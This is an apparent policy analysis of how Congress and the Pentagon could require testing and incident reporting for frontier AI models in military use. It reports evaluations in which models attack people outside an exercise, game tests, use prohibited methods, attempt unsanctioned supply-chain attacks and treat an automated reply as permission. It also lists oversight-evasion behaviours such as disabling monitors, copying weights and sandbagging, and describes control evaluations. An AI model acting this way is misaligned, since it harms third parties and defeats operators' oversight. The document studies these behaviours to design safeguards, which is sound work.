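Directives are fast. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational test office with a memo that ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. NSPM-11, the June 2026 presidential memorandum, gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The House's draft of the next defence bill would allow a year for the same task (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). But a successor can reverse a directive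 just as quickly, and NSPM-11 reversed the Biden administration's rules.

Officials also follow some directives loosely. A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets for "responsible AI", including real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on how 10 AI projects had applied them. Most had taken at least initial steps. Officials on four projects said their requirements did not align with the tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said the document was a memo and "not a department instruction" (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The Pentagon had 378 reported uses of AI in February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, so reviewing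 10 projects cannot establish how common the problem is. GAO nonetheless recommended that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

The Pentagon has used memos to shape its chief AI office, which oversees the tenets. A 2021 memo set out the office's role and placed other offices under its direction. The office could not fully absorb the Chief Data Officer because an earlier NDAA had fixed that official's reporting line, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*. The department later moved the AI office under the under secretary for research and engineering. In November 2026 it renamed the office the "Super Intelligence Office" but officially left its mission unchanged, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

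The restructuring hindered the office's work. It had filled three of its 10 responsible-AI posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill more during the restructuring. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

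A statute would have protected the office's existence, though perhaps not its capacity. Congress created the operational test office by law, yet Hegseth's memo cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, and staffing has only partly recovered. A drafter who creates a testing body should also protect its staff. Section 1507 of the FY2026 NDAA does something similar for cyber testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, it bars the Secretary from eliminating certain red teams, which attack the Pentagon's own systems to find weaknesses, unless he first gives Congress a specified certification.

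### General statutes and contract clauses

A president can command his own officials, but he usually needs a statute to impose new duties on companies. The White House accord of September 2026 relied on promises instead, and Trump called its voluntary standards "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. A general frontier-AI statute can include penalties. For example, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which took effect about three months after the governor signed it. Congress has not passed a federal equivalent, and the FRONTIER Act remains a draft.

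A general statute suits duties that arise before a developer has any particular customer, such as testing a new model for dangerous abilities. The Pentagon cannot waive such a duty to get the model sooner unless the law makes an exception, as SB 53 does where a duty conflicts with a federal contract. A statute is less useful after the model is delivered to a classified network, where a civilian regulator may lack the access to find a violation and the authority to correct it.

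Contract clauses can still apply when the model is on that network. The Pentagon's standard clauses are in the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), which adds to the government-wide purchasing rules. Companies that want the business must accept them, and a company that knowingly misrepresents its compliance risks triple damages under the False Claims Act. But companies can sign without complying. According to the law firm Freshfields, some contractors accepted earlier defence security clauses without investing the time and money needed to understand and meet them.

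The Pentagon's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which assesses whether contractors meet the standards they have accepted. The department announced it in 2019 and finalised it in the autumn of 2025, according to Mondaq. A new department-wide regime for testing frontier models could take as long. Individual contracts can be agreed faster, but each negotiation may produce a different rule.

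The buyer must also agree to a contract clause. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for tasks involving surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the administration had illegally retaliated, according to Financial Express' *What is Autowarcom?*. The ruling limits how the government may punish a supplier, but it does not oblige the Pentagon to accept a supplier's terms. A company can insist on safety conditions only if it is willing to lose the contract, and a competitor may accept the work without them.

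### What an NDAA provision can do

An NDAA provision usually requires the Secretary of Defense to act, to report, or to stop spending until a condition is met. These requirements differ in force because the Secretary faces different consequences for ignoring each one.

A statute may require an agency to create a team or write a policy, but it seldom sets a penalty for missing the deadline. A court can sometimes order an agency to take a specific step that a statute requires, but someone must first show that the failure harmed them, which is hard when the missing step is an internal test of classified software. Enforcement then falls to the armed services committees, which can send letters, hold hearings and write stricter language the following year.

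A duty to report gives those committees information, and the Pentagon loses little by complying. The number of reports Congress requires from the Pentagon rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO data cited by Fortune (2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary who now supervises the AI office, suggested having an AI model draft an annual report in five hours instead of 200. That may be a sensible use of staff time, but a routine report drafted this way is a poor way to learn about failures that officials have not already written down. A duty triggered by a specific event, such as a waiver or a failed test, is harder to satisfy with general prose.

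Congress can discourage delay by restricting a programme's funds until a requirement is met. Section 1509 of the FY2026 law restricts money for Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme to link the services' sensors and weapons, until the Secretary provides a framework for guiding investment and measuring progress. If the law had only required the framework, the programme would lose no money when it was late, but under section 1509 the programme's managers need the framework to get their money. An official who knowingly spends money that Congress has made unavailable may also break the Antideficiency Act, which carries criminal penalties.

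Congress could do the same with frontier models by withholding money for deployment until an evaluation is complete. The restriction would have to name a narrow activity, or it could stop unrelated work. Such limits often apply to a single year's money, so Congress would need to renew them. The Pentagon would probably resist and ask for the power to waive the limit in an emergency.

### What Congress enacted in the FY2026 NDAA

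The FY2026 NDAA became law on 18 December 2025. Four of its provisions come closest to frontier safety requirements for the Pentagon.

| Section | Requirement | Main kind of duty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1061 | Notify Congress of waivers of the autonomous-weapons directive | Report | Within 30 days of each waiver; no expiry |
| 1513 | Write a security framework and apply it to AI contractors | Write rules | Status update by 16 June 2026; no deadline for the framework or the rules |
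| 1533 | Create a team, write an assessment framework, then assess major AI systems | Plan, then test | Team by 1 June 2026; framework by 1 June 2027; assessments by 1 January 2028 |
| 1535 | Create an AI Futures Steering Committee | Committee and report | Committee by 1 April 2026; report by 31 January 2027; ends 31 December 2027 |

Of the four, only Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to test its AI. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), puts the chief AI officer in charge of a team from across the department. The team must write standards for performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. It must also write procedures for using other agencies' assessments, so a company might not have to repeat a test that a civilian agency had already run. ARI, an advocacy group that says it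 helped the section survive final negotiations, considers the section a lasting institutional basis for oversight.

The duty to test covers only "major" systems, which must have at least 500 users a year and connect to an important information system. It excludes systems used solely for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues argue that these exclusions may leave out the most advanced and riskiest systems. For instance, a model that helps 40 cyber operators plan attacks would fall below the user threshold however capable it was. A drafter could also require testing for any frontier model that has access to classified data or can act on a military network.

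Section 1533 also does not require the Pentagon to withdraw or repair a system that fails. The Secretary must brief Congress within 30 days of completing each stage, so if the Pentagon never completes a stage, no briefing is due. If the briefing were tied to the stage's deadline instead, the Secretary would have to explain a delay.

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, however, created a "Barrier Removal Board" to target whatever slows AI adoption, and it treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". Kraus (2026) warned in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that the assessment framework might therefore turn out less safety-oriented than its text suggests. The statute outranks the strategy, but a team that has to define "governance structures" for itself can satisfy both with weak standards.

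Section 1513 is the strongest of the four on security. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), its strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national-security systems, and the framework must cover incident reporting. It applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the Pentagon under a "contract or other agreement", wording broad enough to include Other Transaction agreements. The Pentagon must amend the DFARS "or take other similar action", so it could use a quicker but less uniform method than a formal regulation. The Secretary must also weigh the security benefits against the effects of slowing AI development. The section covers theft and tampering, but not whether an untampered model deceives its users.

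Directive 3000.09 normally requires senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before use, but the Deputy Secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need. Section 1061 has required notice of these waivers since its enactment. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* shows that the notice must be unclassified, though it may include a classified annex, and that the duty covers "any successor directive". The Pentagon therefore cannot escape the duty by reissuing the policy under another number. It could still loosen the directive so that fewer weapons need a waiver, but the FY2024 NDAA requires a briefing on any change.

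The Pentagon does not have to tell Congress if a waiver lasts longer than the period given in the notice. Basumallik and colleagues recommend requiring an update in that case, and regular reports on waivers with no end date. The same requirements would suit any future waiver of a frontier-model test.

Section 1535 creates a planning committee, co-chaired by the Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, that must meet at least every three months. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), the committee must write a policy for evaluating and governing AI "more advanced than any existing" systems, including any that approach artificial general intelligence. It does not have to test any models. Its seniority could still matter, since two of the department's most powerful officials would have to agree on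 a policy, but Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. Basumallik and colleagues worry that busy senior officials will delegate the work to subordinates who can write a report but cannot settle disputes.

The intelligence agencies, including the CIA, have separate provisions. According to Kraus, section 6603 calls for testing standards for common uses of AI, and section 6602 requires each agency to track the safety and effectiveness of the systems it buys or builds. Like most of section 1533, these provisions call for written standards and record-keeping. As he describes them, neither requires a system to pass a test before it is deployed.

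### Which 2026 deadlines the Pentagon met

The public record does not show whether the Pentagon met its 1 April deadline to create the steering committee. In March, Senator Banks wrote to Hegseth asking for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. Basumallik and colleagues found no public material by 30 June showing that the committee existed or had met. The law does not require an announcement, so the lack of one does not prove that the Pentagon missed the deadline.

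The other 2026 deadlines are just as hard to check. Section 1534 gave the Pentagon until 1 April to create a task force on isolated computing environments for AI experiments, and until 1 August to brief Congress on it. The section 1533 team was due on 1 June, with a briefing within 30 days, and the security update was due on 16 June. The briefings and updates all go to congressional committees. The staffing figures give some reason to doubt that the Pentagon set up the section 1533 team, since the office that leads it was struggling to do its existing work, but they do not show that the Pentagon failed to do so.

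The steering committee's report, due on 31 January 2027, will be easier to check because the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. A committee created late might have met only three or four times by then, according to Basumallik and colleagues. For new requirements, Congress could ask the Pentagon to publish a one-line notice of each completed milestone without revealing sensitive detail.

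### Writing the tests into an Other Transaction agreement

Pistillo and Stix proposed using the Other Transaction agreements through which the Pentagon bought its first frontier models. This route needs no new law. Most terms in these agreements are negotiable, so officials can add a requirement without waiting for a change to the DFARS. Pistillo and Stix meant this as an interim measure while the government wrote its guidance on AI assurance.

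The process starts with a prototype agreement, under which a company might adapt its model for a classified network. Before testing begins, the two sides write "success metrics" into the agreement. Pistillo and Stix would include acceptable failure rates for evaluations of deceptive or unauthorised behaviour. The agreement would also set the testers' access, time and resources, and the number of tests they run. Without those details, a company could pass because the testing wasn't thorough.

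Testers then run the evaluations and compare the results with the agreed rates. For a sensitive use such as warfighting, the acceptable rate might be zero. An approving official decides whether the company has met the metrics and so completed the prototype. Federal law allows a successful prototype to lead to a follow-on production agreement, often without another competition. Pistillo and Stix would make that agreement depend on the evaluation results, so a company whose model failed would have to fix it or lose the larger deal.

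A contract clause gives the Pentagon leverage over a company, and it can start with the next agreement. Adding the clause to an existing agreement would require the company's consent, although the Pentagon could refuse a production award until the company accepted. Because the terms are negotiable, officials can also update the required tests as evaluation methods improve, which is much harder to do by statute.

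The condition does much less to restrain the Pentagon. The approving official works for the Pentagon, and the metrics may include subjective measures. Pistillo and Stix accept that researchers cannot yet set a precise threshold for deceptive behaviour, and they treat failure rates as a way to identify clearly unacceptable results. An official under pressure to deploy could therefore describe a worrying result as tolerable. If the results were too poor to describe that way, the Pentagon and the company could amend the agreement. The Pentagon might also buy the same model through an ordinary contract without the condition. Neither side has much reason to object, since both want the sale to go through.

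A written metric still has some value in that situation, because someone has to sign the decision that the prototype succeeded, and an auditor can later compare that decision with the test results. But the agreement itself does not give auditors a right to see those results or Congress a right to be told about amendments.

Congress could supply both without writing the tests itself. It could require every prototype agreement for a frontier model to include evaluation metrics, and allow a waiver only if a named senior official signed a written justification and notified Congress within 30 days. Section 1826 of the FY2026 NDAA contains a comparable safeguard, though for a very different purpose. It exempts nontraditional defence contractors from certain cost and pricing rules, and the Pentagon can set that exemption aside only if the head of the contracting office makes a formal determination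 and notifies Congress. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* predicts that such determinations will be rare.

Congress could make the condition even stronger by limiting funds. It could bar the Pentagon from spending money on production use of a frontier model, under any type of agreement, until the Secretary certified that the model had met its metrics or sent Congress a waiver. Covering every type of agreement would prevent the Pentagon from avoiding the condition by using an ordinary contract. The Secretary could still certify a doubtful result, but would have to do so in a formal statement to the committees that control the department's budget.

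The restriction should also apply to substantially changed versions of the model, which the approval rule in S. 4656 does not clearly cover. A production agreement can last for years and remain in force after the version that passed the tests has been replaced.

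## Setting the tests a model must pass before military use

Limiting funds until a model meets its metrics achieves little if the metrics are easy to meet. Someone has to decide which behaviour counts as a failure, how often it may occur, and how many trials are needed to check this. The Pentagon has long had a procedure for making these decisions about weapons.

The office that buys a system writes a test and evaluation master plan, which sets the tests, measures and thresholds in advance. Developmental testing then checks the system against its specification, and operational testing checks whether ordinary troops can carry out the mission with it. Federal law bars a major weapons programme from moving beyond low-rate production until operational testing is complete.

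Pentagon guidance adds two principles for AI, reliability and governability, which Pistillo and Stix took as their starting point. A reliable system should "dependably do well what it is designed to do" and dependably avoid undesirable behaviour. A governable system is one that its operators can disengage or switch off when it misbehaves.

### Where a general-purpose model fits badly

The procedure relies on a system having a specification. An anti-tank missile has a range, a set of targets and a required hit rate, so testers can write a plan that covers most of what it will do. A general-purpose model may summarise a supply report and then help a cyber team read network logs, and nobody can list in advance everything its users will ask for. Section 1533 of the FY2026 NDAA deals with this by tying the level of assessment to a model's "ultimate use case-based risk". But Basumallik and colleagues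 point out that Congress did not define that phrase or set any performance threshold.

Models also change faster than test programmes do. The Pentagon's first assessments under section 1533 are due by January 2028, and developers release new frontier models many times a year. The tests go out of date too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, spent five months building a simulated company network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, Engadget reported in December in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A Pentagon plan written at the start of a two-year programme would face the same problem.

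Unlike a missile, a frontier model can suspect that it is being tested, and it sometimes writes this in its reasoning. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect after a real incident in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack people uninvolved in the exercise during one of AISI's cyber evaluations. The investigators recreated the situation in simulation for several models. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never went through with the attack. The investigators thought this improvement might come partly from the model's greater awareness that it might be being tested.

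A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse, because it may attack targets more readily if it thinks they are simulated. Testers therefore cannot correct for awareness by raising or lowering every score. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of September 2026, out of some comparisons because it showed too much awareness of the simulation for them to trust the results.

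Cheating can also distort test scores. AISI found that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in one set of cyber tests sometimes took shortcuts or used prohibited methods. According to The Decoder, the rate ranged from 7.8 percent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. An evaluator who counted only completed tasks would credit these models with skills they had not shown.

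### Apollo Research's proposal

In their proposal for Apollo Research, Pistillo and Stix kept the Pentagon's procedure and added new tests to it. Since no evaluation can prove that a model is reliable, they suggested something like a background check, in which testers look for evidence against the model. Their list covers these behaviours:

- disabling the mechanisms that oversee it
- copying out its own weights
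- underperforming on purpose
- sabotaging a task or system
- secretly passing information to outsiders
- gaming the measure of its success
- secretly gaining access to restricted tools
- lying about facts, including its own actions

Some of these tests need care in a military setting. For example, a commander may want a model to draft messages that mislead an enemy, so a test plan would have to distinguish deceiving an adversary on request from deceiving the operator.

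Because these tests may miss a dangerous model, Pistillo and Stix would also test the restraints around it, such as monitoring its reasoning, requiring human approval for consequential actions and limiting its access to sensitive resources. In these "control evaluations", human testers play the part of a misaligned model and try to get past the restraints. The results are informative only if the testers are at least as good at this as the model would be, and if the restraints work as well in the field as in the laboratory. The armed forces may find the second condition difficult to meet, because an operator who approves one request a minute in a test may approve hundreds in a crisis without reading them.

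The tests are ordered to limit the harm a bad model can do during testing. Developmental testers would first run all the evaluations in a controlled environment, and only models that seemed reliable and governable enough would go on to operational testing. Operational testers would repeat the evaluations in realistic settings, starting with low-stakes work such as document automation and giving the model few permissions and only unclassified data. They would expand its access in steps, because a misaligned model could leak any secrets it was given.

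Operational testers would send any worrying behaviour back to the controlled environment. For example, if a weaker but more trusted model flagged a suspicious output, the testers would save the tested model's situation at that point and run thousands of simulations to see what it might have done next. Pistillo and Stix also suggested planting realistic opportunities to misbehave, but acknowledged that these become harder to build as models get better at recognising tests.

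Before testing began, the master plan would set acceptable failure rates and testing conditions, as the success metrics would in a prototype agreement. A plan might allow no more than a stated number of covert leaks over several thousand tests. It would also account for circumstances, perhaps tolerating some misbehaviour if testers had told the model to pursue a conflicting goal, but disqualifying a model that did the same without that instruction. Here too, the agency that wants the model would choose the rate, and it could choose a lenient one.

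Evidence from 2026 gives good reason to observe what models do as well as ask them questions. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 growing evidence that the person it was about to attack was real and outside the exercise. With enough evidence, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. It still attacked in every run, even with 16 added pieces of information. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would do harm. A questionnaire about the laws of war would therefore reveal little about how a model would behave during a long operation.

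### What section 3 of S. 4656 would require

Gillibrand's bill would turn some testing into a legal condition for using AI in high-consequence work. U.S. Senate text gives the Secretary of Defense 180 days to set up a process for designating such uses, and it makes these categories automatic:

- selecting targets for nuclear weapons, or launching or detonating them
- supporting decisions about lethal targeting, including by combining intelligence or recommending targets
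- supporting cyber operations intended or likely to have effects outside the Department's own systems
- autonomous weapons, including those that a human operator supervises
- tracking, profiling or scoring people in the United States

The Secretary must also designate any other category that poses a material risk of death, unlawful force, strategic surprise or major mission failure, among other harms. A designated use cannot always be approved, because the bill separately bans the nuclear uses and restricts the domestic ones.

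The senior official who clears a use must determine in writing that it meets eight minimum requirements. Each leaves something to the official's judgment.

| What the Department must complete | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|
| Realistic developmental and operational testing, with adversarial conditions "where feasible" | The number of trials and the result that is good enough |
| Legal and policy review | Whether a doubtful opinion prevents approval |
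| A record of missions, environments, limitations, failure modes and assumptions | Whether anyone must fix a serious failure mode |
| Clear procedures for operators to start, override or stop the system | Whether testers must show that stopping it works |
| Fallback procedures in case of failure, compromise or strange behaviour | How long a unit must be able to work without the system |
| Logs and records that support investigations | How long the Department keeps them |
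| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Which findings would suspend the approval |
| Suitable training, doctrine and tactics | Whether operators must retrain after an update |

The bill sets no minimum performance that a model must reach. It requires testing "sufficient to assess" performance and reliability, and testing can meet that requirement even if the model performs badly. An official could record a model's failure in a third of its trials as a known limitation, approve a fallback plan and sign. The phrase "as appropriate to the application" also gives the official room to shorten a step. Signing would still carry some political risk, because the Secretary would have to send Congress a summary of the testing 15 days before deployment, except in extraordinary circumstances. But that notice covers only the first deployment of a category, so a second targeting tool might need none.

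The testing requirement also does not mention deception or unauthorised action. The bill's definition of a reportable incident covers both, so a contractor would have to report them if it discovered them, but the Pentagon would have no explicit duty to look for them before approval. Adding them to the testing requirement would take only a few words.

Writing a maximum error rate into the statute would be a poor remedy. Basumallik and colleagues warn that thresholds set in law can go out of date quickly and be hard to change. No single rate would suit every use, either. A one percent rate of serious error might be acceptable for planning supply routes but not for recommending people as targets.

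Congress could instead require the Department to set its own maximum failure rates and keep to them. The statute could say, "The official may not make the determination unless test results meet failure rates recorded in writing before testing began." The notice to Congress could then include both the chosen rates and the results, so the committees could see whether the Department had relaxed its standard from one system to the next.

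### Voluntary testing before release

Executive Order 14409 deals with models before their wider release, regardless of who later uses them. It gave agencies until 1 August to develop classified cyber benchmarks and a voluntary framework for early government access, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* explained that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", working with officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the civilian cybersecurity agency. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The administration reportedly considered mandatory reviews but dropped the idea, according to the Miami Herald.

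A score above the order's threshold brings a model to the government's attention but does not block its release or military use. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) noted that, because the threshold is classified, officials could widen or narrow the reviews without public notice. Classification would also make it hard for outsiders to check a defence contract that relied on the threshold.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models by agreement with their developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a year of CAISI evaluations of the company's models' abilities in cyber, chemical and biological work. CAISI also found two new security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. Its specialists combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting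 attack worked about half the time. Such tests would help a military customer learn whether an enemy could take over an agent, but CAISI cannot make a developer or the Pentagon act on its findings.

Testers do not need the developer's cooperation to evaluate an open-weight model. AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, one such model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber capability. The Pentagon could order similar tests of a model that a military unit had downloaded and modified.

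Few people can test the copy of a model that runs on a classified network. Testers need clearances, a recognised need to see the information and, in practice, the consent of the agency that controls it. The NSA qualifies and already runs the classified benchmarks, but it is part of the Department of Defense. The armed forces' own testers also belong to the department, and the Pentagon chooses which cleared contractors may help them. CAISI has published work on commercial models, but its staff would need the Pentagon's permission to examine a model fine-tuned on secret data.

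CAISI could reduce the problem by testing the commercial model and giving its tests to the Pentagon, whose staff would run them again on the classified copy. If the results differed, the Pentagon would know that fine-tuning had changed the model's behaviour. A cleared reviewer outside the department would still have to check the Pentagon's conclusions.

In late November, testing under the order was still voluntary and run by the NSA, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI supports federal testing of advanced models, possibly through CAISI.

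### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose a master plan requires that fewer than 1 percent of a model's missions involve unauthorised action, and testers see none in 300 simulated missions. If *p* is the true failure rate and *n* is the number of independent runs, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n* when *p* is small.

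If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its true failure rate is below 1 percent, because a model with a rate of 1 percent or higher would pass all 300 less than one time in twenty. The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so 30 clean runs would support only a claim of "below 10 percent", and "below 0.1 percent" would take about 3,000. If one run fails, testers need about 473 runs in total, with no other failures, to support the 1 percent claim.

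If a command used a model for 1,000 missions a day, a failure rate "below 1 percent" could still allow up to ten unauthorised actions daily. A drafter should therefore set the maximum failure rate based on how often the armed forces expect to use the model and how many failures they could tolerate.

A strict rule can also reject good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5 percent meets the 1 percent standard but has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Evaluators could distinguish good models from bad ones more reliably by using more runs and allowing a few failures.

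The plan must also keep testers from repeating the test until the model passes. A model with a true failure rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If testers discarded failed sets and started again, it would have a roughly even chance of passing within 14 attempts. Testers should count every attempt and restart the count only after someone has changed the model or its restraints.

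The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but often they are not. AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra used 100 scenarios and ran each of them five times. If a future model passed all 500 runs, the formula would put its failure rate below 0.6 percent. But if runs of the same scenario always ended the same way, the testers would have only 100 independent results, enough to support a rate below 3 percent. The estimate also depends on the scenarios resembling real missions and the model behaving in tests as it does in use, and extra runs can't ensure either.

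Running simulations need not cause much delay. In AISI's hardest cyber test, a median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Engadget. At those figures, 300 runs would cost about $50,000 and take roughly two days if testers ran 100 at a time. Building the test took five months, so the Pentagon would save far more time by preparing its tests before choosing a model than by cutting the number of runs. Field trials with troops are slower and more expensive. If a unit could manage only 30, those trials could not by themselves show a failure rate below 1 percent. They would mainly help check whether the simulations resembled real conditions.

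### Applying the rules to GPT-6 Astra

AISI's September 2026 evaluation shows how a bad result would be treated under these rules. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models difficult cybersecurity exercises with defined targets. In each simulated scenario, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be available by accident. The evaluators recorded whether a model tried to plant malicious code in software outside the exercise, which nobody had asked it to do. The models could not reach any real system.

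Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took this step in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. GPT-5.5 never took it, but that result is weaker evidence because GPT-5.5 faced fewer scenarios. Some runs also ended before a model could get past an earlier stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

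The evaluators asked for scenarios likely to produce the behaviour and switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified its actions by citing signs that it was in a simulation. Souly and colleagues still found the behaviour concerning, partly because the model also attacked targets that it had described as probably real. The missing filters may make the test more relevant to a cyber command, which might want a version with fewer of them.

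OpenAI, by contrast, reported that in its own tests GPT-6 Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra's conduct received 34 serious flags across 54,218 tasks (about 0.06 percent), compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

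Both results can be right, because OpenAI sampled a wide range of tasks while AISI looked for one kind of misconduct under pressure. If a rule set a 1 percent limit without specifying the scenarios, GPT-6 Astra would pass on OpenAI's test and fail on AISI's. Someone other than the supplier should therefore choose at least some of the scenarios, including ones in which the model has run out of permitted options.

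Suppose the Pentagon wanted to use the tested version for cyber operations against foreign networks and counted AISI's result as part of its own developmental testing.

| Rule | Would the result block use? | What would have to happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's proposal | Yes, if the plan allowed a failure rate well below 29% | The model stays out of operational testing, and the Pentagon withholds any production award that depended on the result |
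| S. 4656, section 3 | No | The Department records the failure mode, and a senior official decides whether it has completed the eight requirements |
| S. 4656, section 5 | No | OpenAI reports the behaviour, if the model is on the Secretary's list and the Pentagon did not already know |
| Executive Order 14409 | No | Nothing that depends on the model's conduct |
| CAISI agreements | No | Nothing binding; the company may choose to fix the problem |
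| FY2026 NDAA, section 1533 | No | The Pentagon assesses the model by January 2028 if it is in a "major" system, with no set consequence for failure |

Only Apollo's approach would stop the model, and only if the plan set a low enough limit. GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3 percent would pass a 10 percent limit but fail a 5 percent one. Without a limit fixed in advance, an official could describe GPT-5.6 Sol as a great improvement on its successor and approve it.

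Test results might also change how S. 4656 treats a defensive use. A tool that only guarded the Pentagon's own networks would ordinarily fall outside the cyber category. But that category includes operations "reasonably likely" to affect outside systems, and a lawyer could argue that such effects are likely if the model acted outside its assigned targets in testing. Congress could settle the point by requiring approval whenever testing had shown this behavior.

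Approval procedures might not restrain the model either. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked misconduct, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission at least once in 82 percent of runs. It always received an automated message telling it to use its best judgment, and in 44 percent of runs it treated this as permission. Souly and colleagues found that it sometimes did so after writing that the message probably hadn't come from a human. The bill's requirement for clear override procedures should therefore include a test in which nobody answers the model's request, and the model should pass only if it waits.

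The Pentagon or the developer could try to fix the problem and test again. When Souly and colleagues added one sentence to the same ten scenarios, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number of runs with the most severe behaviour fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. That rate, about 8 percent, would still fail a 5 percent limit. Any later pass would apply only to the model, instructions and safeguards tested, so the Pentagon would have to keep them unchanged in the field or repeat the test.

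## Writing the rules for reporting incidents

Even a thorough test plan will miss some failures, so the Pentagon also needs a way to learn of them once a model is in use. Three proposals would provide one: section 1501 of the House's FY2027 defence bill, section 5 of S. 4656, and S. 5601.

The House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee's May 2026 draft of section 1501. The full committee kept the programme when it approved the bill in June, according to MeriTalk, but it rearranged other parts. For example, section 212 on the Defense Innovation Unit became section 214 in the version that the committee reported on 15 June, which is reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). Anyone citing section 1501 should therefore check its number and wording against the newest print.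 The notification system in S. 5601 grew out of an earlier bill, S. 4656, according to The Vanguard USA.

| | Section 1501 (House) | S. 4656, section 5 | S. 5601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, serious loss of performance, near misses, exploitable weaknesses | Theft of weights, foreign espionage, supply-chain compromise, data poisoning, serious vulnerabilities, worrying model behaviour, anything the Secretary adds | Material security incidents such as theft or sabotage, serious vulnerabilities, worrying model behaviour |
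| Who reports | Unspecified; troops, staff and contractors may use a protected channel | Companies that supply a designated frontier model | AI contractors above the bill's spending thresholds |
| To whom | An official whom the Secretary designates | Under Secretary for Research and Engineering | The Pentagon |
| By when | "Prompt", with no number of days | 72 hours for the first four categories; seven days for vulnerabilities and behaviour; no deadline for the last | 72 hours for acute national-security risks; seven days for vulnerabilities and behaviour |
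| What reaches Congress | A yearly report from 2027 to 2031, with counts and trends | Notice of each incident within seven days | Notice within seven days of a 72-hour report; one general report within a year |
| What protects the reporter | No retaliation by the department for a good-faith report alone | Nothing for individuals; procedures to guard secrets | Nothing in press accounts of the bill |
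| What becomes public | Nothing automatically, though the yearly report is unclassified | Nothing | Nothing in press accounts of the bill |

### Security breaches and worrying behaviour

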